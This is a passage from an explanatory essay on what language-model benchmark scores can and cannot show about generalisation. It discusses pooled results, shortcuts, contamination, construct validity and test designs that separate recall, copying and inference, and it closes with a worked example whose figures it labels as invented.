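Only exact recall clearly fits the account that the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 examples of exact recall with 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork, the average result again pointed to the middle layers. They note that this conclusion would be wrong for 67% of the examples. They suggest that exact recall may dominate the average because the model is more confident in those answers.

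Pooling can also distort the size of an effect. If a sample were half exact recall and half guesswork, blocking the subject would cause an average fall of about 60%, the figure Geva and colleagues reported for their mixed sample. The match could be a coincidence, but the researchers also think the earlier results averaged over these two kinds of prediction.

The sets are not perfectly separated, because the filters detect only that a heuristic could have produced an answer, and they miss some cases. A subject's Wikipedia page views are also an imperfect guide to what a model has memorised. The heuristics set uses invented people and the exact-recall set uses well-known subjects, so some of the difference between them may be due to how familiar the names are.

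Even so, the internal differences were large enough that a small classifier could use causal-tracing results to identify the kind of prediction. It was right 72 to 78% of the time in three models, compared with 25% by guessing. Researchers who study how models recall or combine facts should therefore separate correct answers by how the model probably produced them before averaging the results. Otherwise, they may describe a mechanism that produced only a minority of the answers.

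## What a benchmark score can show about generalisation

A benchmark score counts a model's correct answers but doesn't record how the model reached them. Recall, copying, guessing and inference can all lead to the same answer, so high scores are open to a sceptical argument:

1. A score is an average over different kinds of query.
2. A model can answer most of the queries by copying from the prompt or recalling facts from training.
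3. A high score therefore does not show that the model can infer.

Even if the argument is sound, the model may be able to infer. The score would just be poor evidence of it.

### What an average hides

A score that covers more than one query is an average, which misleads only if results differ between queries. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B did well on historical queries but very badly on non-historical ones.

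A score can also hide differences between attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

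These figures probably overstate how unreliable the models are on easy questions in general, because each group started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the test provides little direct evidence about relational facts.

The method would still be useful for such facts. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes are random, it will answer about 89% of questions correctly four times in a row, compared with 97% if it always fails on the same questions. Varying the wording is also informative, because a model may have learned a fact in only one form.

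Repeated runs can also reveal differences between models that look similar after one run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. The uncertainty ranges of their first-run scores had overlapped.

### How often a shortcut works

The share of queries that have a shortcut varies by benchmark. Nearly all of YAGO's test facts are repeats, compared with only about half of ICEWS14's. The reversal rule answered most queries in FB15k but almost none in its repaired version.

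In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need the evidence for each hop of a multi-hop question that comes with passages. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, removed the evidence for one hop at a time and asked again. The behavioural necessity rate is the share of removals after which the model no longer answers correctly, averaged over these questions. Suppose a question asks for the chair's home town, and the model is given one passage about the chair and another about her home. If it still answers correctly without the first passage but not without the second, the rate for that question is 1/2.

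These are the averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, in percent:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with all evidence | Accuracy with one hop removed | Necessity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 74.5 | 17.0 |

Removing a similar amount of unrelated text hardly changed accuracy, so the missing evidence caused the drops. But the models could usually answer correctly without it, even on MuSiQue, whose makers had tried to exclude shortcuts. All three datasets are several years old and their questions are about real people and places, so the models may have recalled many of the missing facts.

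Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and complete paths to wrong answers. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at the Harbor Museum, and his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at the West Museum. A model that looks only for a museum can't determine which one is correct. The necessity rate rose to 94.4%, and the three models still answered 68.5 to 83.5% of the questions correctly. Most of their wrong answers were the ones at the end of a false path.

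The sceptic is therefore right about many existing benchmarks, but relational questions need not contain shortcuts. The rebuilt test also distinguished better between models. Their scores were within 2.6 points of each other on the original questions and 15 points apart on the new ones.

A high necessity rate is more informative than a low one. If removing a fact stops the model from answering, the model needed that fact. But a model that can answer without the fact may still have used it when it was available, even though it had another way to reach the answer.

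### Shortcuts that a model doesn't use

The fact that a shortcut would have been enough to answer correctly does not prove that a model used it instead of inferring. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A version of the language model RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, so the data contained a shortcut, but the version that saw both sentences was right 91% of the time.

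The researchers then selected examples that a simple model could solve and edited the first sentence so that the correct label changed. In one example, the second sentence describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original first sentence places her in a lush green field, and the edited one places her in the Sahara. A model that ignored the first sentence would repeat the old label and be wrong every time. The full model had learned to use the first sentence despite the shortcut. It was right for at least 76% of the examples in five of the six kinds of edit, though only 42% in the sixth.

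That result came from one model on closely related tasks. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the same approach more widely and found that some models do rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and data, so each benchmark needs its own check.

Even a model that answers from part of a question may be reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options. From these alone, GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions. Some of the models' written reasoning was shallow. For a question about exothermic reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. At other times, the models guessed what the question was. Their guess matched the meaning of the real question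 83% of the time when they chose the correct answer, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one.

Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as weak evidence, since it may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Even if it does, the benchmark is still flawed, because reconstructing a question from its options is a different skill from the one the question was meant to test.

Contamination does not prove that a score is too high either. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched the general-knowledge test MMLU for questions whose answer options three older models could reproduce word for word. The models' accuracy on these questions was about 47% lower than on the rest. But a model can reproduce the options without knowing which is correct. Almost 900 MMLU questions about moral scenarios share the same four options, which a model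 could copy from examples in its prompt. If these made up most of the supposedly memorised questions, the low accuracy may only mean that moral scenarios were hard for small models.

### Repetition as a form of generalisation

Copying past facts can be a way of generalising, contrary to the sceptical argument, because many facts persist or recur. A footballer usually stays at a club for more than a year, and governments that consulted each other last month will probably do so again. A program that has learned how long such patterns last can use this to make predictions for dates it has never seen.

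*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines good generalisation roughly as successfully transferring knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experiences. A model that repeats past facts meets this definition when its predictions are correct. Among the reasons for testing generalisation, the paper distinguishes a practical one, to find out where a model will be useful, from an intrinsic one, to find out whether it learned the task as intended. A high forecasting score can be good evidence that a model will be useful but poor evidence that it learned the task as intended.

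Repeating past answers fails when circumstances change. Suppose Mira Doss, the chair, moves to Kelland and the company's meetings move with her. For a program that uses only past meetings, the same query now has a different answer, which Hupkes and colleagues call a label shift. For a program that also uses where the chair lives, the rule is unchanged and only the input is new, which they call a covariate shift. A test needs such cases to distinguish the two programs, and a benchmark has few of them if most of its facts stay the same from year to year.

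Low scores should be interpreted as carefully as high ones, because nobody can reliably predict some events, such as next year's accidents. A score on new events should therefore be compared with the best achievable score, not with 100%. The best achievable score is usually unknown, but it is at least as high as the best score from any method that could not have seen the events. If a model scores far higher than all such methods on events that are hard to predict, its training data may have described those events.

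Many tests of combining facts also forbid models from writing out intermediate steps, so their results do not carry over to models that are allowed to do so. ImplicitHop's low scores on long chains are one such result. In Greenblatt's tests, letting models write out their reasoning removed most of the difficulty.

In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades or longer. Kelly and colleagues cite a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The models could not have memorised proofs that nobody had written, so their failures on relational benchmarks do not indicate that they are generally unable to go beyond memorised answers.

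### The claims a benchmark can support

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence for the claims people base on it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. They recommend defining an ability before testing it, if necessary by stating what it excludes, such as "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning".

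By that standard, a test such as ICEWS14 measures how often a model names the right entity for a dated query. Calling the result "temporal reasoning" is a further claim that needs further evidence. The taxonomy by Hupkes and colleagues helps to specify what that claim could be:

| Test | Kind of generalisation | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Events later than all training data | Temporal | The model predicts later events when the mix of events is similar |
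| Same facts with new names | Robustness | The model does not need the real names |
| New combinations of facts learned separately | Compositional | The model can combine such facts over the number of hops tested |

The claims are narrow because success in one row does not imply success in another. Even within the last row, *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) distinguishes combinations like those in training, unfamiliar combinations, and chains longer than any in training. A good two-hop score is evidence for the kind of combination tested, but the model may still fail at four hops.

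The taxonomy also has a category for studies that only assume that the training and test data differ. A study that prompts a recent model with ICEWS14 belongs in this category unless the researchers can search the model's training text. The events to be predicted come after the facts in the prompt, but probably not after the text the model was trained on.

A broader claim, such as that a model is good at inferring relational facts, needs agreement between several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

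Forecasting benchmarks have given mixed results on the first condition. RE-GCN beat the recurrency baseline on ICEWS14 but lost to it on the similar dataset in TGB 2.0. Researchers could check the second condition by comparing models' forecasting scores with their scores on a test of pure repetition. If models rank in the same order on both, but in a different order on a test of two-hop inference, the forecasting benchmark is mainly measuring repetition.

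### What better designs rule out

Researchers have several ways to narrow down the explanations for a score:

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score non-historical queries separately | Copying the correct answer from the retrieved context | Recall, popularity and guesses from names |
| Compare with simple rules | The rule as a full explanation of a higher score | Better rules and other shortcuts |
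| Rename the entities | Recall of facts about them and guesses from their names | Copying |
| Filter out shortcuts | Known associations between subject and answer | Associations in text that outsiders can't search |
| Check single facts first | Missing facts as the reason for a wrong answer | Shortcuts behind a right answer |
| Use events after the training date | Recall of the event | Repetition and plans announced in advance |
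| Remove a needed fact | Answers that do not depend on it | How the model uses the fact |

The single-fact check matters most when a model fails. Without it, Karmim and colleagues' near-zero scores on joined questions could have meant that their model had forgotten the facts. The filters matter most for successes such as Yang and colleagues' result for country bridges, which is convincing because they had removed the questions with the most obvious associations.

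Some of the designs cannot be combined. Suppose a researcher renames every entity and scores only non-historical queries. If the answer is now "osm raeti" and the prompt never mentions it, a model that has not trained on the renamed graph has no information that points to it. Renaming is more useful when the answer appears in the prompt under another relation. When the answer does not appear in the prompt at all, the best protection against recall is to use events after the model's training date.

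The supply of such events runs out as new models train on later text. In *Beyond Known Facts* (January 2026), Amalvy and Huang tried to solve this by inventing future facts. A program called TLogic learned rules from past facts in the knowledge graph YAGO and used them to forecast 4,209 facts for 2026. A language model then wrote a short news-style text for each fact, such as one about Jacques Jones joining the football club K.V.C. Westerlo on 11 January 2026.

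The resulting dataset, YAGO 2026, tests whether a model can extract the subject, relation, object and date of a fact from a text, not whether it can predict the fact. The test works whether or not Jones really joined Westerlo, because the answer is in the text either way. A forecasting test could not use these facts as its answers, because it would then measure agreement with TLogic rather than with events.

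Amalvy and Huang tested a system that used the small model Mistral-7B to extract the facts. Its F1 score, counting only exact matches, was 70.1 on the invented facts and 72.9 on real ones from 2022. Changing the dates on the real facts to 2026 lowered the score only to 72.2, so the unfamiliar year explains little of the gap. They attribute the rest to the facts being new to the model. TLogic's forecasts may also contribute, because they include unlikely combinations of people and clubs, which might be harder for a small model to extract. The gap is small, as one would expect when the answer is in the text and doesn't have to be recalled from memory.

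### A report card for one model

The following example applies these checks to one model, with invented figures. A benchmark has 1,000 forecasting queries. Each prompt contains 50 retrieved facts and a list of every possible answer, so the model can choose an entity that the facts do not mention. The model answers 62% of the queries correctly without writing out any steps. A simple rule based on repetition and popularity answers 53.5% correctly.

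| Kind of query | Queries | Model correct | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fact | 600 | 540 (90%) | 510 (85%) |
| New fact, answer in the retrieved facts | 150 | 50 (33%) | 15 (10%) |
| New fact, answer not in the retrieved facts, event before the training date | 125 | 25 (20%) | 5 (4%) |
| New fact, answer not in the retrieved facts, event after the training date | 125 | 5 (4%) | 5 (4%) |
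| All | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 535 (53.5%) |

Repeated facts account for 87% of the model's correct answers. When the answer is not in the retrieved facts, the model does much better than the rule on events before the training date, but no better on later ones. The rule scores the same in both periods, so the later events were probably not harder, and the model probably recalled many of the earlier ones.

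The 150 new facts whose answers occur in the prompt are the most informative. The model could have chosen these answers by copying, by recall or by inference, so the researchers test them further:

| Test | Correct out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 50 |
| Entities renamed | 47 |
| One unrelated fact removed | 49 |
| One linking fact removed, answer still in the prompt | 18 |
| Original prompt, correct in all four runs | 33 |
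| Each needed fact asked for separately | 141 |
| Written reasoning allowed | 80 |

Changing the names has little effect, so recall does not explain most of the 50 correct answers. Without a linking fact, such as where the company's chair lives, the model gets 32 of the 50 wrong, even though the answer is still there to copy. These 32 answers are the best evidence of inference, and they account for 3.2 percentage points of the 62% headline score. The model may also have inferred some of its other answers, but the tests do not show this.

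The model can find the needed facts for 141 of the 150 queries, so most of its failures come from combining those facts incorrectly or from events that the facts do not determine. Written reasoning adds 30 correct answers, which raises accuracy on these queries from 33% to 53% but, if nothing else changes, raises the overall score only from 62% to 65%.

A second model answers 590 of the repeated facts and 40 of the new ones correctly. Its overall score of 63% is higher than the first model's score without written reasoning, even though the first model answered twice as many of the new facts correctly in that condition.
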